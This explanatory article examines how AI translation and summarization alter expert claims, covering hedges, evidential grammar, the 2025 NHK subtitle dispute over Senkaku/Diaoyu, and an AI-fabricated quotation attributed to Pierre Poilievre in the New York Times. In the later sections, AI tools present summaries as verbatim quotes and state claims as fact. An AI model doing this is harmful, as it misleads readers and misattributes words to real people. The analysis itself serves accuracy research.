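# How AI translation and summarization change the meaning of expert claims

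## What can change when a claim is translated and summarized

Machine translation software converts speech or text from one language to another, and automatic summarization software shortens a text while keeping its main content. Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, now do both, often one after the other, so an English reader might learn about a French press conference from a two-line summary of a translated transcript. The reader usually learns the right topic, but the claim itself is more likely to change. For example, "may" can become "does", and a named scientist can become "researchers".

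A relay is any step in which a person or program restates someone's claim for a new reader. Transcribing, translating, summarizing and rewriting are all relays. Drift is a change in a claim's meaning that one or more relays introduce. Linguists and communication researchers were measuring drift in human work well before language models wrote summaries.

### The parts of a claim

In an invented example, a researcher on Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, tells a press conference, "D'après nos premières mesures à Saint-Denis de La Réunion, le vaccin réduirait d'environ 30 % les formes graves." A careful English translation would be, "According to our first measurements at Saint-Denis, on Réunion, the vaccine appears to reduce severe cases by about 30%." An English news site then reports that a vaccine cuts severe cases by 30%, according to researchers near Paris.

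The translated summary keeps the proposition, the bare statement that could be true or false, which here is that a vaccine reduces severe cases. Almost everything around it has changed. The expressed certainty, meaning how certain the wording is, has increased. The attribution, which covers who made the claim, when and on what evidence, has been reduced to "researchers". The scope, meaning the people, places, times and conditions to which the finding applies, has changed from an island population to a Paris suburb. Among the details, the number no longer has "about" before it, and the place is wrong.

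These parts overlap. "Saint-Denis de La Réunion" is a detail, but it also identifies both the people measured and the team that measured them, so getting the place name wrong makes the scope and attribution wrong too.

Expressed certainty needs the most care because it is easy to confuse with truth. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates it from factuality (whether the claim is true) and from calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). A text can express too much certainty about a claim that later proves correct. Hedges such as "may" or "suggests" are the usual way to lower expressed certainty, and boosters such as "clearly" or "proves" raise it. But counting hedges is a poor way to measure it. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), trained annotators rated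 the certainty expressed in scientific findings, and the number of hedges correlated only moderately with their ratings (0.55). One of the paper's examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", clearly expresses uncertainty but contains no hedge from the standard lists.

Pei and Jurgens also sorted uncertainty into six kinds, according to whether it concerned a number, an extent, a probability, a condition, a recommendation, or the author's own reading of the finding. Sentences that expressed doubt about a probability sounded much less certain overall, while doubt about a number was barely related to how certain a sentence sounded. On that evidence, losing "réduirait" from the Saint-Denis sentence does more harm than losing "environ".

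The proposition itself can also be stated more or less strongly. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) graded causal wording on a seven-step scale in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. The first step is no statement, and the second is a statement that there is no relation. The third is "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", followed by "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and, at the seventh step, "increases". The Saint-Denis claim starts on the fifth step and ends on the seventh.

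A single sentence can also strengthen some parts of a claim while weakening others. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a paper that found fathers' conversations about weight were correlated with dieting among adolescents. The public version said that parents who talk to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. This widened the scope from fathers to parents and turned a correlation into a cause. But the word "could" made the new sentence sound less certain than the original, so a check on certainty alone would have classed the report as cautious.

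A translation program's uncertainty about what a text means is different from the expert's uncertainty about her claim. For example, a program may assign about equal probability to two readings of "Saint-Denis", but the researcher knows where she works and is uncertain about the vaccine. Translating her words as "possibly in Saint-Denis" would attribute to her a doubt she never had, and dropping "appears to" because the translation is easy would remove the doubt she expressed.

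### From speech to headline

A spoken claim commonly passes through a transcript, a translation, a summary and a headline. Some models translate directly from audio, and a single model can translate and summarize in one pass. When the steps are separate, each usually works only from the previous step's output. The speech recognizer receives the sound, including pauses and tone of voice, but often not the speaker's slides. The translator receives the words without the sound, and in live use may receive them a fragment at a time. If the talk was in French and the translation is in English, the summarizer receives only the English, so it can't distinguish an ambiguity in the French from a clumsy phrase. The person or model writing the headline may have only the summary.

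The Saint-Denis sentence might travel like this. All the wording is invented.

| Step | Works from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The team's data | D'après nos premières mesures à Saint-Denis de La Réunion, le vaccin réduirait d'environ 30 % les formes graves. |
| Transcript | The audio | d'après nos premières mesures à saint-denis de la réunion le vaccin réduirait d'environ 30 % les formes graves |
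| Translation | The transcript | According to our first measurements in Saint-Denis from the meeting, the vaccine would reduce severe cases by about 30%. |
| Summary | The translation | Researchers in Saint-Denis, near Paris, report that a vaccine reduces severe cases by about 30%. |
| Headline | The summary | Vaccine cuts severe cases by 30%, according to researchers near Paris |

The location is the first detail to change. "La Réunion" (the island) and "la réunion" (the meeting) sound the same, and the transcript lacks the capitals that distinguish them. The translator uses the more common meaning, and the summarizer cuts the resulting "from the meeting" because it doesn't fit the context. That leaves only "Saint-Denis", the name of both the island's capital and a better-known town just north of Paris. The summarizer then adds "near Paris", although nobody at the press conference mentioned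 Paris, which is more than 9,000 kilometres from the island.

The doubt expressed by the French conditional "réduirait" is lost in two stages. The researcher used the verb to show that her result was not yet firm. The textbook translation is "would reduce", but an English reader takes this to mean that the vaccine would reduce severe cases under some unstated condition, such as if regulators approved it or enough people took it. The summarizer then removes the unclear condition by writing "reduces". Someone who compared only the translation with the summary would blame the summarizer, although the translation had already lost the researcher's doubt. Translating the verb as "appears to reduce" would have preserved that doubt and let the summarizer keep it.

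The translation renders "premières" as "first", but the summary omits both the word and the measurements it described, so readers no longer learn that more data are coming. The translation renders "environ" as "about", which stays in the summary but is cut from the headline to save space.

The loss of "nos" ("our") is the easiest to miss. A third-person summary cannot keep "our" as it stands, but it could say "the team's own first measurements". A reader who sees only "Researchers report" can no longer tell that the speaker was describing her own data, or that there were measurements at all. The headline still has an "according to", so it looks properly sourced and would pass a check that only requires an attribution.

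### How grammar marks doubt and hearsay

The conditional was easily lost in that chain partly because languages differ in how they mark the source of a claim. An evidential marker is a word or verb form that shows whether the speaker saw something, inferred it or was told it. Many languages build these markers into the verb, but English mostly does not.

French journalists use the conditional for information they pass on without vouching for it. Kronning (2018), in *Epistemic modality and evidentiality in Romance*, gives the example "Kadhafi serait malade", which he translates as "Gaddafi is reportedly ill". Replacing "serait" with "est" would make the sentence a plain assertion. The same verb form also expresses hypotheses, polite requests and the future as seen from the past, so a translator has to work out which use is meant. Tóth (2013), in *Non-prise en charge et évidentialité à travers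 les langues*, examined 70 articles from the monthly *Le Monde diplomatique* and found 414 conditionals, of which only 57 were the reporting kind. A program that treated every conditional as a hypothesis would be right most of the time.

German can mark a claim as hearsay by changing one letter of the verb. "Der Impfstoff wirkt" means that the vaccine works, while "Der Impfstoff wirke", in the reporting subjunctive, means that somebody says it works. *Redewiedergabe in verschiedener Form*, a comparison of reported speech in German and Norwegian novels and newspapers, found that German writers can use this form in sentences that stand on their own, which Norwegian does not permit. A German reporter can write "she said" once and relay a speech for a whole paragraph, with every verb still showing that the words are hers. English is like Norwegian in this respect, so its writers have to repeat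 "she said" or trust the reader to remember it. If a summarizer takes a sentence without "she said" from the middle of the paragraph, the claim will look like the reporter's own.

Turkish speakers choose between verb endings in nearly every statement about the past. "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" means that Ahmet saw Ali, and suggests that the speaker witnessed it. "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" means that Ahmet apparently or reportedly saw Ali. The second sentence uses the ending -miş, whose vowel changes to match the verb. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), who give this pair in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, warn that the forms do not correspond exactly to "witnessed" and "hearsay", and their experiment shows why. They asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences whose information always came from someone else, sometimes from a trustworthy source such as a text alert from the municipality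 and sometimes from a weak one such as the lady next door. The speakers chose -miş in 33.9% of completions for weak sources and 23.1% for trusted ones. The ending seems to convey some distrust as well as second-hand knowledge, whereas "reportedly" conveys that the knowledge is second-hand but only hints at distrust.

Programs can also have difficulty in the other direction, when they have to produce the ending. Karakaş and Şimşek gave the same kind of task to ten language models, several of them small and tuned for Turkish, and none a leading commercial system. In the first version of the test, one model from Google's Gemma family shifted towards -miş for weak sources, as people do. Another shifted significantly the opposite way, and a third gave no usable answers. Stronger models may well do better, but these results are a reason not to assume that a model that writes fluent Turkish will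 choose the right ending.

English has to indicate the source of a claim with separate words, such as "reportedly", "apparently", "according to the ministry" or "she said". These words are grammatically optional, unlike the ending of the Turkish verb "görmüş", which can't be removed without leaving the verb unfinished. "Gaddafi is reportedly ill" is still correct without "reportedly", and it is shorter, which suits a summary or headline.

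Like English, Hungarian has no verb form for hearsay, and Tóth gives examples of human translators losing the distinction between hearsay and fact. One French article used the conditional to report that President Obama had given up further incursions into Pakistan, but the Hungarian version states this as fact. Another used the conditional to separate what the writer had only heard about the funding of a Ukrainian election campaign from what the writer knew, and the two became indistinguishable in translation. Other translators preserved the distinction. One used a Hungarian suffix of possibility for an estimate of the number of street children in the world, and another added a phrase meaning "according to the suspicion" to allegations in a Swiss indictment. Tóth doesn't count cases, so the examples show that professionals sometimes lose this distinction, but not how often.

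The Swiss passage is also the closest match to the Saint-Denis sentence, because both combine "selon" ("according to") with a conditional. Tóth, drawing on Kronning, treats the pair as double distancing, in which "selon" shows that the writer is not vouching for the claim and the conditional turns that into an open refusal to vouch. The researcher on Réunion is discussing her own data, so her use of the combination is closer to caution than to refusal. Either way, a translation that keeps only "according to" loses what the conditional adds.

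Machine translation can preserve such marking. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project covering 1,600 languages, tracked ten linguistic features in 120 Russian or Spanish paragraphs as they were translated into English and then into the other language. It scored the retention of evidential meaning at 80% to 100%. A form missing from the English could also reappear in the next translation, as some marked word order did when Russian paragraphs were translated through English into Spanish. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and a form that reappears may come from the conventions of the new language as easily as from the original speaker.

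Languages differ in how much their writers hedge, and these habits can affect a translation. Kranich (2011), in *To hedge or not to hedge*, counted words such as "might", "could" and "perhaps" in English popular science articles, their German translations and articles written in German. The English texts used far more of them than the German originals, and the gap was widest for words that express possibility, like "maybe". German writers tended to prefer words that express high probability, like "probably". The translations fell in between, as the translators had partly adapted the text to German custom and partly kept the English one. Researchers have since measured similar shifts in confidence in machine translation.

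When a German translation drops a hedge, the meaning of the claim does not always change, because some hedges express politeness rather than doubt. In *These forecasts may be substantially different from actual results*, Kranich and Bicsár (2012) distinguish hedges that show real doubt from those that spare the reader's feelings. For example, a web page tells people with several clear symptoms that they "may have a problem with alcohol", although its author has little doubt that they do. A German version without the "may" could be faithful to what the author believes, while a version that kept it might sound less sure to a German reader than the original did to an English one. Kranich and Bicsár concede that it is often impossible to tell which kind of hedge a given sentence contains. They also found that the amount of adaptation depends on the genre. In companies' letters to shareholders,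 the German translations closely followed German conventions and kept little of the English style. For a vaccine result, it is safest to assume that a hedge expresses real doubt.

### How often people inflate findings

Judging how AI changes claims requires a comparison with how people change them. Citing three studies, Belem and colleagues write that around 30% of human-written scientific findings are exaggerated when the media report them. The three studies measured different things, and one gives the figure very little support.

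*Lost in Translation?* (Brechman, Lee and Cappella, 2009) compared 23 press releases about the genetics of cancer, smoking and obesity with 71 news stories that followed. It found no clear drift from the releases to the stories towards determinism, the suggestion that a gene settles the outcome. The press releases already lacked qualifications and used phrases like "fat gene", which pointed to the press office as a source of distortion. A follow-up by the same team, described in the University of Pennsylvania's *Distortions in Genetic Research News* (2010), put most of the loss between the press office and the newspaper. In that study, 40 graduate students in genetics read the original papers and then rated isolated statements for accuracy from one to seven, without knowing where each came from. Statements from press releases averaged 4.78 and statements from news stories 4.0.

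Sumner and colleagues used a much larger sample and a stricter baseline. Their 2014 study compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the underlying papers and 668 news stories, and counted a statement as exaggerated only if it went beyond anything in the paper. By that measure, 40% of the press releases gave stronger advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% of those about animals, cells or simulations made stronger inferences about humans. The researchers regard these rates as underestimates because the papers themselves can exaggerate.

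When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the press release did not. The news stories mostly repeated the claim at the strength the press release had given it. This is a correlation, and some topics may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, but the gap is very wide.

Belem and colleagues cite the sequel, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), which covers 534 press releases from scientific journals. These were more restrained than the universities' press releases. Of the journal releases, 23% exaggerated the advice and 21% the causal claim, compared with 27% and 38% of the news stories. The study also pooled both collections to examine caveats. Only about one press release in seven had any, but when one did, the odds that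 the news story would include a caveat were more than nine times higher, and journalists were no less likely to cover the research.

Wührl and colleagues measured expressed certainty directly, which neither of Sumner's studies did. They paired findings from papers with the same findings in news stories or tweets, and had people with a degree in the field rate each version in 800 pairs. Certainty differed in 60% of pairs. It rose in 33.0% of the news pairs and 32.9% of the tweets, which is presumably where the "around 30%" comes from. It therefore fell in roughly 27%, so the tilt towards overstatement is real but modest. The shift towards broader claims was stronger. News versions were more general than the paper in 42.5% of pairs and less general in 28.5%, and tweets were more general in 67.4%.

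There are two reasons to read the 60% figure with caution. Wührl and colleagues left out pairs in which the two versions were almost identical, so their sample contains more change than science reporting as a whole. The raters also agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.20 for certainty on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters who agree this little would often give the same sentence different marks if they read it twice, so some of the measured changes, upward and downward, must be noise.

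Pei and Jurgens, however, found that news reports sounded less certain on average than paper abstracts describing the same findings. They trained a model on their annotators' ratings of certainty and ran it on 6,586 findings that appeared both in an abstract and in American news. The model's ratings were imperfect, with a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, and scientists tend to state their results most firmly in abstracts. Even with these limits, the result doesn't fit the view that journalists exaggerate the claims of cautious scientists.

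People who relay a claim therefore strengthen it in some respect on the order of 30% of the time, whether in its certainty, its causal wording or the advice drawn from it. This figure is a poor benchmark for certainty distortion in language models. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites whose expressed certainty differs from the source's, so it counts decreases as well as increases. The closest human equivalent is the 60% from Wührl and colleagues, though that figure includes noise.

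## A place name in NHK's live subtitles, 2025

On 10 February 2025, NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, ran a news item on its English-language international channel about China's reaction to a Japan-US summit. The item mentioned the Senkaku Islands, an uninhabited group in the East China Sea that Japan controls and China claims. The Chinese subtitles on the live stream called them the Diaoyu Islands, their Chinese name. NHK shut down the subtitle service in every language that day.

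According to a Jiji Press story in the AI Incident Database, *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), NHK made English subtitles from the newsreader's audio, and Google's software translated those into the other languages in real time. *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025), a Yahoo News Japan story in the same database, gives the fullest account. An NHK employee noticed that Chinese subtitles in the 4 p.m. news read "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Diaoyu Islands under Japanese control". By the time NHK announced the service's closure on 12 February, its staff had found similar cases from the previous four days.

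NHK had shown viewers two warnings: "This is an automatic translation" and "The translation may not be complete." Both were accurate, but a viewer who read them still couldn't tell whether the software or the newsroom had chosen the word "Diaoyu".

The service had started in April 2020 with six languages. Its great advantage was speed. NHK added Ukrainian on 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion (Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union, *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles*, 2022). When NHK closed the service over a Chinese place name, people reading in Thai, Vietnamese and Ukrainian also lost their subtitles.

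In August 2024, an outside announcer on NHK's Chinese-language radio news departed from the script and said that the Senkaku Islands were Chinese territory. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found in *NHK's Problems Related to International Radio Broadcasting, etc* (2024) that the broadcast conflicted with NHK's programme standards and the Broadcasting Act, and the government formally warned NHK. When the subtitles went wrong six months later, NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, blamed "unstable translations" and said, "We must urgently develop NHK's own AI translation system", as the *Japan News* reported in *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025).

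News reports of the incident changed in meaning too. The database's entry, *NHK Terminates AI Translation Service After Geopolitical Naming Error*, marks the Yahoo and Jiji stories as AI-translated. The translated Yahoo headline places the error in "English subtitles", although the story is about Chinese ones. The Jiji story says the service covered ten languages, but it covered nine, with Chinese offered in both simplified and traditional characters. The second warning may also have changed. If the Japanese word was *kanzen*, which can mean "complete" or "perfect", NHK was probably telling viewers that the translation might contain mistakes.

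The biggest addition is in an AI-generated summary from the OECD's incident monitor. *NHK Halts AI-Driven Multilingual Subtitles Over Translation Error* describes the mistake as "triggering regulatory intervention". According to all three press reports, NHK itself decided to end the service.

### Whether "Diaoyu" was a mistake

The software arguably got it right. Diaoyu is the usual Chinese name for the islands, and translators routinely replace a place name with the one their readers use, just as an English subtitle correctly gives "Lake Geneva" for the French "lac Léman". A Chinese reader would have known which islands NHK meant, and the statement that Japan controls them is true under either name.

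But people argue about who owns these islands by arguing about what to call them, so a Japanese public broadcaster that writes "Diaoyu" appears to have adopted China's side of the dispute. The translation kept the claim intact but attributed to NHK a name it would never have chosen. "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" is especially odd because it combines China's name with Japan's administrative map, which neither government would do.

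The software could have kept the Japanese name by writing it in the Chinese forms of its characters, 尖阁诸岛, as Japan's foreign ministry does on its Chinese-language pages. Some readers would have found that less familiar, but they would have seen which name the broadcaster had used.

The right name can change from one sentence to the next, depending on whose words the sentence relays, so "Senkaku" was not necessarily right throughout the subtitles. The item was about China's reaction. Suppose that a Chinese official had complained about "Diaoyu" and the English newsreader had paraphrased the complaint using "Senkaku". A Chinese subtitle with "Diaoyu" would then have restored the official's own word, while one with "Senkaku" would have made him use Japan's name. The two phrases that NHK objected to look like the newsroom's own description, so NHK had good grounds to call their translation unsuitable.

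A reporter writing in her own voice can avoid choosing between two place names by giving both and saying who uses each. *S. Korea protests Japan's continued territorial claims to disputed islets* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, does this for a different dispute, describing the islets as "called Dokdo by South Korea and Takeshima by Japan". But later, when describing who controls them, the article uses only "Dokdo". Staying neutral throughout an article takes effort, and a live subtitle has much less room to give both names.

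### The same rule applied to Dokdo

Koreans have objected to a similar translation of the name Dokdo, a territory that South Korea controls and Japan claims. On 28 April 2026, Seo Kyungduk, a professor at Sungshin Women's University in Seoul, pointed out that Google Translate changes "Dokdo" to "Takeshima" when translating into Japanese. He said this was clearly a mistake, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dokdo or Takeshima, Kimchi or Paocai?*. He cited the Japanese subtitles of a Netflix variety show as a better example because they spelled out the Korean name in Japanese script.

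Comparing the complaints makes a deliberate national bias in the software look unlikely. "Senkaku" became the Chinese name for Chinese readers, which offended Japan, and "Dokdo" became the Japanese name for Japanese readers, which offended Korea. In both cases the software gave readers the name they would normally use. But NHK was a known speaker with a known position, whereas a person who types a single word into Google Translate might want to know what Japanese people call the place, in which case "Takeshima" is a useful answer.

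Seo's second example is harder to defend as a choice of name. Google Translate rendered "kimchi" in Chinese as "paocai", which he said is a completely different food. The Korean government's guidelines have prescribed another Chinese word, "xinqi", since 2021, but a program that follows common usage will be slow to adopt a government-prescribed word. The OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy*, another AI-generated summary, presents both examples simply as mistranslations and omits Seo's name, so one man's judgement about a disputed name reads as a fact about the software.

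Maps often show different names depending on the reader's location. Asia Business Daily's *Google Labels Dokdo as "Liancourt Rocks" in 42 Countries* reported that Seo's followers in those countries saw "Liancourt Rocks" on Google Maps, which is neither side's name, while users in Korea see "Dokdo" and users in Japan see "Takeshima". Seo objects to this too. The method doesn't carry over to a translated speech, because the speaker has already picked a name.

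Giving both names doesn't make a sentence neutral, either. In October 2025 Seo found that an AI summary on Naver, South Korea's largest web portal, listed "Dokdo (Takeshima)" among Japan's territories, along with the Senkakus and some Russian-held islands. Financial News' *Naver AI Labels Dokdo as Japanese Territory?* (2025) reported that the summary cited Japan's foreign ministry. The ministry does claim all of these places, so "Japan claims" would have made the sentence true. Naver corrected the summary after a user reported it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Searching for "Japanese Territory" on Naver Shows Dokdo*. This was a worse failure than NHK's because the summary presented a government's claim as fact.

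People make that kind of error too. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Dokdo Governed by Japan"?*, in May 2026 *The Guardian* corrected an article on Japanese curry that had implied Japan governs Dokdo.

### How a program settles on a name

A translation program learns from large numbers of texts and their translations. It writes its output piece by piece, generally picking a next piece that is likely given the source sentence and what it has written so far. Chinese texts overwhelmingly call these islands Diaoyu, so the program will tend to use that name in a Chinese sentence about them. Google's software presumably did this for NHK. Small changes in the surrounding words can change which name the program picks, which would fit Inaba's complaint about instability and the *Japan News* report that only some of the subtitles had the Chinese name.

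More context would not necessarily have helped. A request to a translation service typically contains a text and a pair of languages, but nothing to show that the text is a Japanese broadcaster's own wording. A chat model can take that information as an instruction, but only if somebody writes it.

The output language may also affect the point of view a model expresses. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, asked models in English and Mandarin about disputes between the United States and China. They presented each proposition along with its reverse, so that a model that agreed with everything would score as neutral. All 11 models, including the American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in newer models. It tested GPT 5.6 Sol,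 Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 statements about the Russia–Ukraine war in 112 languages, and the balance between Russia-leaning and Ukraine-leaning answers varied with the language. Both experiments measured opinions, and a model that leans one way in its own answers might still translate faithfully. But the results make it less surprising that translating a statement can change which side it favours.

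Most names are not disputed, but translation programs still get many of them wrong. In *SemEval-2025 Task 2*, Conia, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a competition on names that a word-for-word translation would get wrong. The Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye*, for example, is *Il Giovane Holden*, literally "The Young Holden". The organisers chose well-known books, films, people, foods and places whose names differ sharply between languages, and had GPT-4 write a short English question about each. For each of ten languages, at least three native speakers translated every question and listed the acceptable forms of the name. The benchmark has more than 50,000 questions, and a system's score is the share of names it translated into a listed form.

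The best system that had to identify the names by itself got 77.1% of them right. Some teams gave their systems the correct database entry for each name, and the best of those got 89.1% right. Even with the correct entry, systems sometimes made mistakes because they translated a name literally instead of using an official title that looked unrelated.

The organisers also scored the translations with COMET, a standard automatic measure of overall quality. The system that got 77.1% of names right scored 91.8, and another that got 45.3% right scored 91.7. A wrong name barely affects a score that depends mostly on fluency, and a reader who doesn't know the original will probably miss the error too. These percentages come from deliberately difficult names and from models of the GPT-4o generation, so they aren't a reliable estimate of the error rate of a current system on ordinary news.

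A perfect score in this competition would not have prevented NHK's problem. The reviewers checked, among other things, that the translators had used the most common name in the target language, and "Diaoyu" is presumably the correct answer by that standard.

*ATD-Trans* (Higashiyama, Ouchi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models translate place names. Professionals translated 90 Japanese travel blog articles into English, and the researchers tested eight models on part of the collection. All eight were versions or adaptations of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which Meta and Google released in 2024. Depending on the model and the amount of context, the models matched the professionals on 39% to 62% of place names in blogs about Japan and 69% to 84% in blogs about trips abroad, probably because Japanese bloggers write about famous places when abroad but about small shrines and bus stops at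 home. When the researchers replaced every place name with a code such as L001, the models copied nearly all the codes correctly and the gap in overall quality between the two sets shrank, so the names had caused much of the difficulty.

One of their examples is 白石, which can be read "Shiroishi" or "Shiraishi". Several places in Japan write their names this way. In the blog, a nearby shrine and a festival show that the writer means Shiroishi in Miyagi Prefecture. As with "Saint-Denis", several places share a name, and reading more of the text can show which one is meant. The Senkaku problem is the opposite, because the islands have several names. To choose one, the translator has to know who is speaking, and reading more about the islands won't settle it.

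When Higashiyama and colleagues gave the models the professional translators' place names in advance, accuracy rose to nearly 100% for every model. Taking names from a public map database worked much less well. The database's English names for places in Japan differed from the professional translation about a quarter of the time, and supplying them lowered the best model's accuracy on the Japanese blogs from 62% to 57%. A name that differs from the professional's isn't always wrong, though. Without the database name, one model wrote "Outer Shrine" for part of the Ise shrine where the professional had "Geku", and either could be right depending on what the translation is for.

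NHK could therefore have dealt with "Senkaku" by adding it to a list of fixed terms. Somebody would have to foresee every sensitive name and enter it in every output language. The list would also change the Chinese official's "Diaoyu" in the earlier example to "Senkaku".

### What live speech adds

A transcription error probably played no part in the NHK incident. If the English subtitles had garbled "Senkaku", the translation software would be unlikely to have produced a name for the right islands. In other broadcasts, transcription errors can change the meaning before translation begins.

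NHK's older system for Japanese captions took a lot of human work at this step. *日本語字幕の現状と多言語字幕の放送への適用* (roughly, "The current state of Japanese subtitles and the application of multilingual subtitles to broadcasting"), a 2014 NHK presentation, describes feeding a newsreader's voice straight into speech recognition software. In a quiet studio, with calm speech, the software got at least 95% right, which was good enough for staff to correct the rest by hand. For sports, with crowd noise and several excited people talking, NHK employed a person to listen and repeat the words calmly into the software.

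An English newsreader speaks roughly 150 words a minute, so an accuracy of 95% would leave seven or eight wrong words every minute. Recognition has improved a great deal since 2014, but the remaining errors matter disproportionately because they tend to fall on names and figures. Recognition software, like translation software, favours likely sequences of words, so it may replace an unfamiliar surname with a common word that sounds similar. A wrong number often can't be detected from the sentence alone. "Fifteen patients" and "fifty patients" are both good English, and a translator who sees only the text has no reason to question either.

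Hesitations are a different problem, because captioners and software often remove them to make the text readable. Suppose a researcher says, "It cuts, well, it seems to cut severe cases by, um, thirty percent." A careful edit keeps the correction, "it seems to cut," but a careless one keeps "it cuts" and loses the hedge. Even the careful edit removes the pause before the number, which may have been the only sign that she was unsure of it.

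Live translation also has to begin before the speaker has finished, which is a problem in languages that put the verb at the end, where the hedge may come last. The Japanese sentence "Wakuchin wa kiku to kangaerarete imasu" has roughly the order "vaccine, works, that, is thought". A program that starts translating after "kiku" will display "The vaccine works" and then have to revise it. If it waits for the end of the sentence, the subtitles fall further behind the picture. For an expert's claim, waiting is usually less harmful than revising, since someone may read, copy or summarize the first version before the correction appears.

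Speech recognition software often estimates how likely its transcription is to be correct. It may rate "fifteen" and "fifty" as almost equally likely, but a simple chain of programs passes only the higher-rated word to the translator, so the uncertainty is lost at the first step. Writing "about fifteen" would not preserve it, because readers would think the researcher was unsure of the number.

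## False quotations and missing sources in AI-assisted news

On 14 April 2026, the *New York Times* published a sentence written by an AI tool as a quotation from Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, who had not said it. The article was about Prime Minister Mark Carney securing a majority in Parliament, and the false quotation was about members of Poilievre's party who had left to join Carney's Liberals.

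*The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) describes how a reader discovered the error. The article dated the speech to March, but the reader, Iris, could not find the remark in Poilievre's March speeches. On 15 April, Iris asked about it on Bluesky in reply to a post by the reporter, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, who heads the paper's Canada bureau. The paper corrected the article on 1 May. A spokesperson said the delay occurred because the reporter did not regularly use Bluesky. The quotation also ran in print, on page A7, according to a blog post, *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

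### The printed words and the real speech

The original article quoted Poilievre as saying that "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left", they should resign that night and "run in a by-election tomorrow". The corrected article quotes a speech he gave in April. He began with "My personal opinion is" and said that when members of Parliament break their word to voters by switching parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out".

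Both versions are critical of politicians who switch parties, and both give voters a say. But the printed version is a demand that particular people resign at once, while Poilievre actually proposed a general rule. Under his rule, voters would have to start the process, and a defector whose constituents didn't mind could stay. He also presented the proposal as a personal opinion, a hedge missing from the printed version.

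The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced part of the editors' note on his blog. In it, the editors state that Poilievre did not call these politicians turncoats in the April speech. That leaves open whether he has used the word elsewhere.

The spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool, which the *Times* would not name, returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like transcribed quotations. Neither the editors' note nor the spokesperson mentioned translation, and the error could have occurred without it. The note describes the text as a summary of Poilievre's "views about Canadian politics", whereas the spokesperson called it a summary of his comments. If the note is right, the sentence may not come from any one speech, which might explain the wrong month.

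The reporter had a link to the video and could have checked the quotation against it. The editors wrote that she should have checked what the tool returned. Cyca finds this far too mild and thinks the paper should treat the case as seriously as any other fabrication. She cites the paper's own policy, which requires any use of generative AI to start from "factual information vetted by our journalists". The editors are right that a check would have caught the error, but the tool had labelled its own sentence as a transcript, and a reporter in a hurry is most likely to skip the check when she thinks she already has the speaker's words.

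Two months earlier, the technology site Ars Technica had retracted an article for a similar reason. The site admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that the article attributed AI-generated quotations to a source who never said them. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, lists the Poilievre case alongside columns by invented authors. An editor can expose an invented author by checking who the person is, as the Mississippi Free Press did when the name on an invoice didn't match. That check doesn't expose a false quotation, because the reporter and the speaker are both real, so an editor has to compare the quotation with the speech itself.

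### Quotation, paraphrase and summary

A quotation repeats a speaker's exact words. A paraphrase restates a particular statement in the writer's own words, and a summary condenses a longer stretch of speech, omitting most of it. All three can be accurate, but they differ in who is responsible for the wording. If the *Times* had written, without quotation marks, that Poilievre wanted the turncoats to resign, a reader offended by "turncoats" could have complained to the paper. The quotation marks attributed the insult to Poilievre, so his opponents could have asked him to defend it.

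A tool's fair summary of a speech becomes a false quotation if somebody puts quotation marks around it. A check that only compared the meaning of the article and the speech would miss this error. In the *Times* case, the meaning had also changed, so the paper made two errors in one sentence.

An editor who sees a paraphrase may check what the speaker actually said, but a quotation already seems to give the exact words. Writers who later repeat the quotation will copy it word for word because changing a quotation is normally a mistake.

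When a quotation is translated, the words inside the quotation marks are the translator's. Readers usually accept this if the translation follows the speaker phrase by phrase. If the quotation marks enclose a translated summary, readers get neither the speaker's words nor a close translation of them.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, has worked with the BBC to classify such errors. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists 38 ways in which AI answers about the news go wrong, and four of them concern quotations. A fabricated quotation is completely invented, while an altered one partly matches what somebody said. A quotation can also have the right words but the wrong speaker. For example, ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a description of Ukraine's minerals deal that came from his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. The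 fourth error is to leave out the quotation marks, which presents the speaker's wording as the writer's own and is the reverse of the Poilievre error.

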